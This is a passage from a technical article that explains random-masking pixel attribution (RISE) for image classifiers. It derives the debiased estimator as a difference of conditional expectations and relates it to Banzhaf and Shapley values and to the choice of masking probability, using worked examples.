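# Pixel attribution by random masking: the difference of conditional expectations and its estimator

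## What random masking measures, and the notation

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns a set of numbers, usually one probability for each class it can recognise. A pixel attribution is a map, the same size as the image, that gives each pixel a score for how much it raised or lowered one of those numbers. Most papers show it as a heat map over the image and call it a saliency map or importance map. Random masking is one way to compute it. The user hides random parts of the image, runs the classifier, records the number, and repeats this a few thousand times. Each pixel's score is the average number over the runs in which it was visible, minus the average over the runs in which it was hidden.

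Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), show a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a standard image classifier, also detects a cow. Their map for the class "cow" highlights the one black sheep. They suspect that the training data held too few black sheep. They may well be right, but this is a guess, because the map only locates the pixels that go with a high cow score.

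A map like this concerns one prediction on one image. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from interpretability, by which they mean how far a person can predict or audit a model's behaviour from its structure. A good map of one sheep photograph does not show how interpretable the model is in this sense.

### Working from inputs and outputs alone

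Random masking is often used because the user has no access to the model's weights. It needs a forward pass through the network for every mask. A user with access to the weights could instead compute a gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a pixel changes, in one backward pass. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021), written at Volkswagen, mentions car makers who have to validate black-box models from their suppliers.

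Random masking also works across architectures without new code. For this reason, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks as a control. If a method tailored to one architecture beats RISE, the paper attributes the advantage to the tailoring. This is slightly generous, since poorly chosen RISE settings would produce the same gap. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark that covers both vision transformers and convolutional networks, includes RISE and occlusion, an older, related method.

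Some researchers also distrust gradients. In *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) point to experiments in which certain gradient-based maps hardly depended on the classifier's weights, and so worked more like edge detectors than explanations. Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass, as failing this test of dependence on the weights, and the plain gradient as passing it.

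### From one sliding patch to many random holes

The simplest way to measure importance without looking inside the model is to remove one thing at a time. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko did this in 2008 for classifiers in general. They defined a feature's contribution as the model's prediction minus its average prediction when only that feature varies. Zeiler and Fergus did it for images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). To test whether the network located the object or just used its surroundings, they moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This procedure is now called occlusion.

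In one of their pictures, of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature inside the network responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, which internal activity alone would not have shown. A later variant fills the square with random pixel values because a uniform patch can accidentally add a new feature to the image (*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016).

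Removing one value at a time can miss values that matter, though. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives a short example, the expression (1 OR 1), which equals 1. Masking either value alone leaves the result at 1, so both values seem irrelevant. That can't be right, because together they determine the result.

Photographs have this problem too. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a picture of seals in which one small region, with part of a face and some whiskers, is enough for the classifier to be over 90% confident. Destroying the prediction requires removing a much larger region, because the rest of the picture contains more evidence of seals.

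*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) gives a rough estimate of how common this is. It uses the definition of a minimal sufficient explanation from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), which is a smallest set of image patches that preserves at least 90% of the classifier's confidence in the full image. The search for such sets covered 5,000 images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, with each image cut into a 7 × 7 grid. About 30% of the images had more than one set, when any two sets were allowed to share at most one patch. The search did not try every combination, so the true share could be higher. In such an image, a grey square over one set leaves the other in view, and occlusion may then record almost no drop.

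Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy is to consider every subset of the features, but n features have 2ⁿ subsets, so they sample them. Random masking also samples subsets. Suppose two regions of an image carry the same evidence, and the score is 1 if at least one of them is visible and 0 otherwise. We hide each region independently with probability 1/2. When the first region is visible, the score is always 1. When it is hidden, the score is 1 only if the second is visible, so the average is 1/2. Each region's credit is the difference between these averages, 1/2, whereas occlusion gave it 0. Redundancy still makes evidence look weaker than it is, because the credit shrinks as the number of copies grows, but it stays above 0. With five interchangeable regions, each gets 1/16.

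*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. In its table, occlusion and RISE differ only in the summary, which is "remove individual" for occlusion and "mean when included" for RISE. The paper traces the whole family back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance. Occlusion compares a single pair of images, while random masking compares two large groups of images that are otherwise alike on average, like the two arms of a randomised trial, provided that each part of the mask is drawn independently.

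### Score, mask and replacement

Let X be the image and λ (lambda) one of its pixels. The *score* f is the single number under study. Petsiuk and colleagues use the probability of one class, while Sarpong and Commey use the logit, the raw value that the network computes before converting its outputs into probabilities. These scores can produce rather different maps because a probability already close to 1 has little room to rise. A map is therefore hard to interpret unless the score is stated with it.

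A *mask* M assigns each pixel a 1 if the pixel stays and a 0 if it goes. The classifier needs a full grid, so something has to stand in for a hidden pixel. That is the *replacement* R, an image of the same size as X: plain grey, perhaps, or a blurred copy of X. The masked image is

M⊙X + (1−M)⊙R

where ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Take a pixel of brightness 200 whose replacement has brightness 120. With M = 1 the second term drops out and the pixel stays at 200. With M = 0 the first term drops out and it becomes 120. A soft mask also allows values in between, which blend the two: M = 0.25 gives 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140. Dabkowski and Gal wrote masked images this way in 2017, with the letter A for the replacement, and Brunke and colleagues do the same. Petsiuk and colleagues write only X⊙M, which is the same formula with R equal to zero everywhere.

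Once X and R are fixed, the score depends on the mask alone. Draw the mask at random and the score becomes a random quantity too. Its *expectation*, E[f], is the average score over all possible masks, in which each mask counts in proportion to its probability. A *conditional expectation* is the same kind of average over only some of the masks. E[f | M(λ)=1] is the average over the masks that keep λ, and E[f | M(λ)=0] is the average over the masks that hide it. The attribution is the gap between them:

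Δ(λ) = E[f | M(λ)=1] − E[f | M(λ)=0]

Δ(λ) is positive when the score tends to be higher with the pixel visible, and negative when it tends to be lower. Hatakeyama and colleagues define their map by this difference, whereas the original RISE map uses only the average score with the pixel visible.

Δ(λ) depends on the replacement and the way masks are drawn, as well as on the pixel and the model. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on choices of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which two explanations of the same prediction agreed poorly, with a median rank correlation below 0.5.

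The *keep probability*, p = P[M(λ)=1], is the chance that the mask keeps a pixel, and the *masking probability*, q = 1 − p, is the chance that the mask hides it. RISE uses p for the keep probability. MC-RISE, the extension to coloured masks by Hatakeyama and colleagues, uses p_mask for the masking probability, although the same paper uses p for the keep probability one section earlier. A user who copies a keep probability of 0.1 into p_mask hides a tenth of the image instead of nine tenths. At 0.5 the two conventions agree, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. The letter M also stands for the mask in Petsiuk and colleagues' formulas but for the model in Hatakeyama and colleagues'.

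### Three regions and eight masks

A small example makes the averages concrete. Take an image with three regions, A, B and C, each of which the mask keeps or hides as a block. Say that A is a dog's face, B is its body, C is the wall behind it, and the score is the probability of "dog". Write a, b and c for the mask's values on the three regions, 1 for kept and 0 for hidden, and suppose that the score follows this formula exactly:

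f = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.1b + 0.2ab

With everything hidden, the classifier returns 0.1. Showing the face adds 0.5, showing the body adds 0.1, and showing both together adds a further 0.2. The wall doesn't affect the score, so c does not appear in the formula.

| A (face) | B (body) | C (wall) | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | kept | 0.9 |
| kept | kept | hidden | 0.9 |
| kept | hidden | kept | 0.6 |
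| kept | hidden | hidden | 0.6 |
| hidden | kept | kept | 0.2 |
| hidden | kept | hidden | 0.2 |
| hidden | hidden | kept | 0.1 |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.1 |

Set p = 1/2 and toss a separate coin for each region. All eight masks are then equally likely. Four of them keep A and four hide it, so each conditional expectation is a plain average of four scores:

E[f | A kept] = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.75

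E[f | A hidden] = (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.15

The difference, Δ(A), is 0.60. Occlusion, which hides only A, lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, a drop of 0.7. Both figures are correct. Occlusion measures the face's effect only when the body is visible, so its figure includes all of the joint 0.2. Under random masking, the body is visible half the time, when the face adds 0.7 to the score, and hidden the other half, when the face adds 0.5. The average of the two is 0.60. For the body, occlusion gives 0.3 and random masking gives 0.20.

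Eight masks are few enough to list in a table, but a 7 × 7 grid of cells allows about 563 trillion. For a real image, the user therefore has to estimate these averages from a sample of masks.

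## From a sum over all masks to a difference of two averages

Δ(λ) is the difference between the average scores of two sets of masks, those that keep pixel λ and those that hide it. The sets change from pixel to pixel, so applying the definition directly to a 224 × 224 image would mean sorting the masks 50,176 times, once per pixel. Basic probability lets us avoid the sorting by rewriting both averages as weighted sums over all masks. The weight on each score depends only on p and on whether the mask keeps the pixel.

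### The average over masks that keep a pixel

Capital M stands for the random mask, and lower-case m for one particular mask that the draw can produce. Write f(m) for the score under m, and P[M=m] for the chance of drawing it. In the three-region example there are eight possible m, each with chance 1/8 when p = 1/2. The average score over the masks that keep λ is

E[f | M(λ)=1] = Σₘ f(m) P[M=m | M(λ)=1]

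where Σₘ means a sum over every possible mask. The last factor is the chance of drawing m once we know that the mask keeps λ. By the definition of conditional probability,

P[M=m | M(λ)=1] = P[M=m, M(λ)=1] / P[M(λ)=1]

The denominator is the keep probability p. The numerator is the chance that the draw is m and also keeps λ. If m keeps λ, the second condition adds nothing, and the chance is P[M=m]. If m hides λ, the two conditions contradict each other, and the chance is 0. Since m(λ) is itself 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, one expression covers both:

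P[M=m, M(λ)=1] = m(λ) P[M=m]

Putting this back into the sum gives the plain RISE map:

E[f | M(λ)=1] = Σₘ (m(λ)/p) f(m) P[M=m]

Petsiuk and colleagues derive it in the same way. A mask that keeps λ gets the weight 1/p, and a mask that hides it gets 0. The masks that keep λ have a total probability of p, so dividing by p makes their probabilities sum to 1. For the dog's face in the example, the weight is 2, and the sum is 2 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/8 = 0.75, the same as the direct average.

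The right-hand side is now an ordinary average over all masks, so random draws can estimate it. Draw N masks M₁, …, M_N, record the scores f₁, …, f_N, and compute

(1/N) Σᵢ (Mᵢ(λ)/p) fᵢ

P[M=m] has dropped out because likelier masks appear more often in the sample. Multiplying each mask by its score, adding the results, and dividing by Np gives the values for the whole image at once. Each run of the classifier therefore contributes to every pixel's value, and the user can discard the mask afterwards. Sarpong and Commey still give RISE in this form, with the same weight, in their 2026 survey.

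### Subtracting the average over masks that hide it

The plain map is awkward to read. In Hatakeyama and colleagues' RISE maps of two road signs, the values run from 0.016 to 0.023 for one sign and from 0.375 to 0.550 for the other. Every value is positive, and neither map marks where helpful pixels end and irrelevant ones begin. Similarly, the wall in the three-region example has a plain value of 0.45 even though it has no effect on the score.

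Their remedy is to subtract the average over the masks that hide the pixel. The derivation runs as before with the two cases swapped. The chance that the draw is m and hides λ is P[M=m] if m hides λ and 0 if m keeps it, which is (1−m(λ)) P[M=m]. The chance of hiding λ is 1−p. So

E[f | M(λ)=0] = Σₘ ((1−m(λ))/(1−p)) f(m) P[M=m]

Both averages are now sums over the same masks, with the same scores and the same probabilities. To subtract one from the other, we only have to subtract the weights:

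m(λ)/p − (1−m(λ))/(1−p)

= [m(λ)(1−p) − p(1−m(λ))] / (p(1−p))

= (m(λ) − p) / (p(1−p))

In the middle line, the product p·m(λ) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. The result is

Δ(λ) = Σₘ ((m(λ) − p)/(p(1−p))) f(m) P[M=m]

and the estimate from N sampled masks is

(1/N) Σᵢ ((Mᵢ(λ) − p)/(p(1−p))) fᵢ

This is debiased RISE. Hatakeyama and colleagues point out that an existing RISE program needs only a new weight to compute it. *BOREx* (Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues, 2022), which refines an existing map with further masks, gives both estimators and adopts the second definition.

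A mask that keeps λ now has the weight 1/p, as before, but a mask that hides it has −1/(1−p) where it used to have 0. At p = 1/2 the weights are 2 and −2. At p = 0.1 they are 10 and about −1.11, because the few masks that keep the pixel have to balance the many that hide it. The balance is exact. A kept pixel turns up with chance p and a hidden one with chance 1−p, so the average weight is

p × 1/p − (1−p) × 1/(1−p) = 1 − 1 = 0

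Adding a constant to every score therefore does not change Δ. If every score in the example rose by 0.3, every plain value would also rise by 0.3, because the plain weights average to 1, but the differences would stay at 0.60, 0.20 and 0. This matters most for logits, whose zero point is arbitrary because shifting all of a network's logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The weights average to zero only if the p in the formula is the p that generated the masks. If a user confuses the two conventions and enters the masking probability q = 1−p, the denominator stays the same, because p(1−p) = q(1−q), but each weight shifts by (p−q)/(p(1−p)). The whole map then shifts by that number times the average score. In the three-region example with p = 0.1, the average score is 0.162, so every value is 1.44 too low. A debiased map whose whole background is far from zero is therefore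 a good reason to check p.

### The difference as a regression slope

The new weight has a familiar statistical meaning. The *covariance* of two random quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. M(λ) has average p, so its covariance with the score is

Cov(f, M(λ)) = E[f·M(λ)] − p·E[f] = E[(M(λ) − p) f]

This is the debiased sum without its denominator. The denominator is the *variance* of M(λ), the average of its square minus the square of its average. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the average of the square is p again, and the variance is p − p² = p(1−p). Hence

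Δ(λ) = Cov(f, M(λ)) / Var(M(λ))

This ratio is the slope of the least-squares line for the scores against the pixel's mask value. The mask value is always 0 or 1, so the line passes through the mean score at each value, and its slope is the difference between the two means. For the face, E[f·a] = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/8 = 0.375 and E[f] = 0.45. The covariance is 0.375 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.15, the variance is 0.25, and the slope is 0.60.

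One could also fit all the pixels together, with one coefficient each. Covert and colleagues prove that when every subset of features counts equally, as it does under independent masking with p = 1/2, the coefficients of the best additive fit are the *Banzhaf values*, which game theorists developed to measure the power of voters. A player's Banzhaf value is the mean result of the coalitions that include the player, minus the mean result of those that don't. If the players are pixels, this difference is Δ at p = 1/2. Original RISE uses only the first mean, without subtracting the second, as both Covert and colleagues and *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) observe.

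The joint fit gives the same coefficients as the separate slopes because independently masked pixels are uncorrelated, so adding one pixel to the regression doesn't change the coefficients of the others. In the three-region example, the best additive formula is 0.05 + 0.6a + 0.2b. It predicts 0.85 with both face and body visible, 0.65 with the face alone, 0.25 with the body alone and 0.05 with neither. The true scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Each prediction is off by 0.05 because no additive formula can reproduce the extra 0.2 that appears only when the face and body are both visible.

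Banzhaf values do not have to add up to the total change in the score, so Δ is not a pixel's percentage share of the prediction. In the three-region example they do add up, since 0.60 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.8, the difference in score between the fully visible image and the fully hidden one. In the example of five interchangeable regions, where any one is enough for a score of 1, each region has a Δ of 1/16. The total is only 5/16, although revealing all five raises the score from 0 to 1. The *Shapley value*, which weights the same comparisons differently, always adds up to the total change and would give each region 1/5.

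### Why debiasing never changes the order of the pixels

The plain map and the debiased map look like rather different explanations, but they are closely related. Every mask either keeps λ or hides it, so the overall average score is a mixture of the two conditional averages:

E[f] = p·E[f | M(λ)=1] + (1−p)·E[f | M(λ)=0]

Subtract this from E[f | M(λ)=1]. What remains is (1−p) times the difference between the two conditional averages, which gives

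E[f | M(λ)=1] = E[f] + (1−p)·Δ(λ)

The plain value is the average score plus a fixed fraction of the debiased value. At p = 1/2, with E[f] = 0.45, the example gives:

| Region | Average when kept (plain RISE) | Average when hidden | Δ | 0.45 + 0.5 × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (face) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B (body) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| C (wall) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The wall's plain value is the average score over all masks, E[f]. This average is the neutral point of a plain map and differs from one image to the next, whereas the neutral point of a debiased map is 0.

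The same relation holds between the two estimates, whatever masks happen to be in the sample. Split the debiased weight into two parts:

(Mᵢ(λ) − p)/(p(1−p)) = [Mᵢ(λ)/p − 1] / (1−p)

Multiply by the scores and average over the sample. The first part becomes the plain estimate and the second becomes the mean of the recorded scores:

debiased estimate = (plain estimate − mean score) / (1−p)

This is algebra, so it is exact even when the sample is far too small. Suppose the user draws four masks, which keep {A, C}, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A}. Their scores are 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.575.

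| Region | Plain estimate | Debiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A (face) | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| B (body) | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| C (wall) | 0.40 | −0.35 |

These are bad estimates. Three of the four masks keep the face, rather than the expected two, so its plain value is above 1, which is impossible for an average of probabilities. But each debiased value is exactly (plain value − 0.575) / 0.5, so the regions are in the same order in both columns.

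The plain and debiased maps rank pixels in the same order, because the mean score and 1−p are the same for every pixel and 1−p is positive. This holds whenever both maps use the same masks and a single p for the whole image. Dividing each pixel's sum by the number of masks that keep that pixel, instead of by Np, can produce a slightly different order.

Hatakeyama and colleagues motivate debiasing by saying that a map should also use the "negative saliency" of each pixel, the average score when it is hidden. This average follows from the average when the pixel is kept and the mean score E[f], so the only new information is E[f], one number for the entire image. They also write that original RISE can only show whether one pixel matters more than another. That is correct for the map alone, but a user who has kept the mean score can convert an old RISE map into a debiased one without running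 the classifier again.

Debiasing therefore does not change the result of any test based on ranking. Examples are the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, which removes pixels from the highest value downwards and measures how fast the score falls, and their pointing game, which checks whether the highest-valued pixel lies on the object. The same is true of μFidelity, which removes random sets of features, all of the same size, and correlates the sum of each set's attributions with the drop in score. Debiasing shifts every sum by the same amount and rescales it, and neither change affects the correlation.

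The case for debiasing therefore rests on readability, which Hatakeyama and colleagues illustrate with examples but do not measure. In their ImageNet maps, made with ResNet50, the background level differs between plain maps but is near zero in all the debiased ones. In one image, the debiased values are positive around a drum and negative around a heart-shaped weight. In another, they are positive around a suit and negative around a necktie. Debiasing thus helps readers see at a glance which parts of the image lower the score.

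Debiasing helps less with thresholds, which were part of their complaint about plain RISE. It gives every map the same zero point but not the same range. Their two road-sign maps have ranges of 0.007 and 0.175. With half of the image hidden on average, as in their experiments, debiasing doubles these to 0.014 and 0.35, so one range is still 25 times the other. If the background of the first sign lies near zero, no pixel in its map can be much above 0.014, and a threshold of 0.05 that works well for the second sign would select nothing in the first map.

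*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) already contains a special case of the identity. It applies RISE to a score that is a constant plus a sum of separate feature contributions. The features are "concepts", patterns that an algorithm extracts from a network's internal activity, but the algebra is the same as for pixels. The RISE value of a feature is the constant, plus half the sum of all contributions, plus half the feature's own contribution. The first two terms are E[f] at p = 1/2, and the feature's own contribution is Δ. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the result.

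The 2023 paper uses the formula to prove that RISE ranks features by their true contributions when the score is additive. The proof omits a factor of 1/2 from the difference between two RISE values, but this does not affect the ranking. The identity holds for any classifier, but it only relates the two maps to each other. If the classifier is not additive, there may be no single "true contribution" for either map to recover.

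### An irrelevant pixel gets zero

If switching λ between kept and hidden never changes the score, whatever the rest of the mask looks like, then Δ(λ) = 0. Hatakeyama and colleagues call this Proposition 1, and it explains the wall's value of 0 in the example.

The proof pairs up the masks. Take any mask m that keeps λ, and let m′ be the same mask with λ hidden and everything else unchanged. Every mask that keeps λ has exactly one such partner, and every mask that hides λ is the partner of exactly one mask. So both averages can run over the masks that keep λ:

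Δ(λ) = Σ f(m) P[M=m | M(λ)=1] − Σ f(m′) P[M=m′ | M(λ)=0]

The next step is the one that needs independence. If the draw decides each pixel separately, then knowing what happened to λ gives no information about the others. The chance of a particular arrangement of the other pixels is then the same whether λ is kept or hidden: a factor p for each other pixel that m keeps, and a factor 1−p for each one that it hides. (In the paper's proof, p is labelled the "masking probability" at this point, although the exponents show that it is the keep probability.) The masks m and m′ agree on all the other pixels, so

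P[M=m′ | M(λ)=0] = P[M=m | M(λ)=1]

and the two sums merge into one:

Δ(λ) = Σ [f(m) − f(m′)] P[M=m | M(λ)=1]

If λ is irrelevant, every bracket is 0, and so is the total.

Each bracket in the merged formula is the effect of revealing λ while the rest of the image stays fixed, so under independent masking Δ(λ) is the average effect of revealing λ over all the surroundings that the masks can produce. For example, the face's 0.60 is the mean of its effect with the body visible (0.7) and with the body hidden (0.5).

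Among the earlier results, only the joint regression and its link to Banzhaf values require pixels to be masked independently. The weights, the slope for a single pixel and the identity between the two maps hold for any way of drawing binary masks that keeps each pixel with probability p. Without independence, the formulas still give the difference between the two conditional averages, but that difference can include the effects of other pixels. For instance, if the masks always hid the wall and the face together, the wall would get the same 0.60 as the face. In practice, RISE draws its masks from a coarse grid, so neighbouring pixels tend to be hidden together.

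Original RISE gives an irrelevant pixel E[f] rather than zero, even when the masks are independent. Sarpong and Commey list RISE as giving irrelevant features zero only under certain conditions. For the plain formula they print, the average score has to be zero. If the score is a probability, it must then be zero for every masked image that can occur.

A pixel can affect the score and still have a value of zero, because its effects can cancel on average. Hatakeyama and colleagues therefore go too far when they use the proposition to justify reading a value near zero as a sign that the pixel has almost no effect. The proof shows only the converse, that a pixel with almost no effect has a value near zero. Suppose a score is 1 when exactly one of two regions is visible and 0 otherwise. With p = 1/2, the average score is 1/2 whether the first region is visible or hidden, so its Δ is 0. Yet switching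 that region on or off always changes the score. Real classifiers are unlikely to behave exactly like this, but milder cases are plausible, such as an object that supports a class in one setting and counts against it in another.

The pairing also depends on flipping a single pixel. BOREx flips the whole mask. It scores the image with only one square visible, subtracts the score with only that square hidden, and treats the difference as an approximation to Δ near the square. If the masks are independent and p = 1/2, the average over many random masks and their opposites is Δ. A single square does not generally give Δ, because its surroundings are fully hidden in one image and fully visible in the other. In the three-region example, the wall gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, the body −0.4 and the face 0.4. The regions stay in the same order as under Δ, but the zero point changes. The preserved order may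 be why Kikuchi and colleagues still reported significant improvements over low-quality starting maps on several standard metrics.

### What "bias" means in debiased RISE

An estimator is biased if its average over many repeated samples differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Plain RISE with binary masks is not biased in this sense, because each term (Mᵢ(λ)/p)·fᵢ has the expectation E[f | M(λ)=1], by the first derivation above, and averaging N such terms leaves the expectation unchanged. The same argument shows that the debiased formula is unbiased for Δ(λ). Both results hold for any number of masks. The face's plain estimate from four masks was 1.05 instead of the true 0.75 because of sampling error, which can go in either direction and shrinks as the sample grows.

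The "bias" that Hatakeyama and colleagues remove is part of the definition of the plain map. Plain RISE estimates E[f | M(λ)=1], which contains the offset E[f] that makes irrelevant pixels look important, while their formula estimates Δ(λ). Using more masks cannot remove this offset. With a million masks, the plain estimate for the wall would be very close to 0.45, which is the correct value of E[f | M(λ)=1] there.

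## Choosing the masking probability

The constant p in the weight (M(λ) − p)/(p(1−p)) also determines which images the classifier receives. At p = 0.9 (a masking probability of 0.1), a pixel is shown or hidden in a nearly complete picture, and at p = 0.1 in a nearly empty one. A classifier can respond to the same pixel very differently in these two settings. Changing p therefore changes the quantity that the map estimates, and using more masks won't make the two maps agree.

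### The backgrounds a pixel meets

Take an image with n regions, each of which the mask keeps independently with probability p. Written out with its probabilities, the average effect of revealing λ is then

Δ(λ) = Σ_T p^|T| (1−p)^(n−1−|T|) [f(T with λ) − f(T)]

Here T runs over every set of regions that excludes λ, |T| is the number of regions in T, and f(T) is the score when only T is visible. The factor before the bracket is the probability of drawing T as the background against which λ appears.

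In the three-region example, the only background that matters to the face is the body. With chance 1−p the body is hidden and the face adds 0.5. With chance p the body is visible and the face adds 0.7. The same reasoning gives the body's value:

Δ(A) = 0.5(1−p) + 0.7p = 0.5 + 0.2p

Δ(B) = 0.1(1−p) + 0.3p = 0.1 + 0.2p

The wall stays at 0 for every p.

As p approaches 1, these values approach 0.7 and 0.3, the drops that occlusion measures. At exactly p = 1 no mask hides anything, so the average over masks that hide λ is undefined, and random masking can only approximate occlusion. As p approaches 0, the values approach 0.5 and 0.1, the effects of showing each region alone on an otherwise empty image. Covert and colleagues call this summary "include individual", the reverse of "remove individual".

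With only three regions, p = 0.9 is already close to occlusion (0.68 against 0.7 for the face). On a finer grid it isn't. A cell in a 7 × 7 grid has 48 others around it, and the number of visible ones varies little from mask to mask:

| p | Average number of other cells visible | Range that covers about 97% of masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 1 to 9 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 17 to 31 |
| 0.9 | 43.2 | 39 to 47 |

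At p = 0.9, all 48 other cells are visible in only 0.6% of masks. Raising that share to 50% would require p to be about 0.986. A map made at p = 0.5 practically never tests a cell against an almost complete or almost empty image.

### How the map can change with p

In the three-region example, a higher p raises Δ equally for the face and the body, so their order never changes. For other scores, Δ can depend strongly on p. In the example with five interchangeable regions, any one visible region is enough for a score of 1. Revealing a region changes the score only if the other four are hidden, so each has Δ = (1−p)⁴, which is 0.656 at p = 0.1, 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9. If the score were 1 only when all five regions are visible, Δ would be p⁴, and the same values would appear in reverse order.

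A low p therefore favours evidence that raises the score on its own, while a high p favours evidence that raises it only in combination with other evidence. If an image contains both kinds and they contribute equally to the score, the first kind ranks higher when p < 0.5 and the second when p > 0.5. Changing p can thus reverse the order of the pixels, which debiasing leaves unchanged.

The sign can change too. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022), a master's thesis on RISE, gives a possible example. In maps of a bull mastiff, the dog's eyes and snout were the least salient part of the picture at high p, but not at low p. The classifier ended in a softmax, which turns logits into probabilities that sum to 1, so a feature that raises one class's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Sakowicz found that the eyes and snout also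 raised the scores for Shih-Tzu and pug, two other short-faced breeds.

A made-up classifier with three classes shows how this can produce a change of sign. With everything hidden, the logits are 0 for mastiff, 0 for pug and 3 for "anything else". The face adds 3 to mastiff and 4 to pug. The body adds 6 to mastiff and 4 to pug. The softmax then gives these probabilities of "mastiff":

| | Face hidden | Face visible | Effect of the face |
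|---|---|---|---|
| Body hidden | 0.045 | 0.212 | +0.167 |
| Body visible | 0.844 | 0.730 | −0.114 |

On its own, the face is evidence for a dog, so "mastiff" gains at the expense of "anything else". When the body already shows that the picture is of a dog, the face mostly favors "pug". The face's Δ is 0.139 at p = 0.1 and −0.086 at p = 0.9. Both values are correct, but a reader who sees only one map would draw the wrong conclusion about the other setting.

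### Banzhaf, weighted Banzhaf and Shapley values

When p = 1/2, every background is equally likely, and Δ is the Banzhaf value. In a yes-or-no vote, the Banzhaf value is the probability that one voter decides the result when each of the others votes by tossing a coin.

For any other p, Δ is the *weighted Banzhaf value*, which is the same average of added effects except that each of the other players takes part with probability p instead of 1/2. *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2014) gives the general theory. A pseudo-Boolean function takes zeros and ones and returns a number, as f does with a mask. For a player whose variable is x, the paper derives the weight x/p − (1−x)/(1−p). This is the debiased RISE weight, which Hatakeyama and colleagues derived for images six years later.

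Marichal and Mathonet allow each player its own probability. A player's value then depends on the probabilities of all the other players but not on its own. So one could keep the centre of an image more often than the edges, as long as the weight for each pixel uses that pixel's p. Marichal and Mathonet also prove that independent masking is the only kind that makes the difference between the two averages a weighted sum of added effects for every region.

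Suppose we reveal the regions one at a time in random order. A region's *Shapley value* is the average change in the score when that region appears. The changes in each order add up to the total change in the score, so the Shapley values do too.

This value is also the average of Δ over all p from 0 to 1. To see why, give each region a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which puts the regions in a random order. A region that arrives at time p finds each of the others already there with probability p, independently. Its expected effect on arrival is therefore Δ at that p, and averaging over arrival times means averaging over p. In symbols,

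Shapley value of λ = ∫₀¹ Δ(λ) dp

The average of Δ over p is 0.6 for the face, where Δ = 0.5 + 0.2p, and 0.2 for the body. These equal the Banzhaf values because the average of a straight line is its value at the midpoint, p = 1/2. For the five interchangeable regions, Δ = (1−p)⁴ is a steep curve, and its average is 1/5, more than three times the Banzhaf value of 1/16. Most of the difference comes from small p.

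On the 7 × 7 grid, the Shapley value gives every background size from 0 to 48 the same total weight. Nearly empty and nearly full images, which masking at p = 0.5 almost never produces, therefore count as much as half-full ones. Whether this is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the classifier's scores on nearly empty and nearly full images.

### The same values as least-squares fits

The additive fit that yields Banzhaf values can also yield the other values if the inputs are weighted differently. LIME, a widely used explanation method, fits an additive formula of this kind to the scores of perturbed inputs and lets the user choose the weight of each input. Covert and colleagues work out which weightings give known values. The coefficients are the occlusion values if only the full image and the images with one region missing count, and the "include individual" values if only the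 empty image and the images with a single region count. Shapley values require weights that increase toward the empty and full images and are infinite for those two, so the formula must match their scores exactly.

Weighted Banzhaf values fit into this scheme if each mask counts in proportion to its probability, as Marichal and Mathonet show. The approximation is then most accurate for the masks that the user is most likely to draw:

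| p | Best additive formula | Face and body (true 0.9) | Face only (true 0.6) | Body only (true 0.2) | Neither (true 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.098 + 0.52a + 0.12b | 0.738 | 0.618 | 0.218 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.6a + 0.2b | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | −0.062 + 0.68a + 0.28b | 0.898 | 0.618 | 0.218 | −0.062 |

At p = 0.9 the formula is nearly exact for the complete dog but predicts a negative probability for the empty image. At p = 0.1 it is nearly exact for the empty image but 0.16 too low for the complete dog. This may be a good reason to prefer a high p when explaining the prediction on the original photograph.

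### Which values are a difference of two averages

One tempting way to also get Shapley values from a single set of masks is to draw a new p between 0 and 1 for every mask, draw the mask with that p, and then subtract the two averages as usual.

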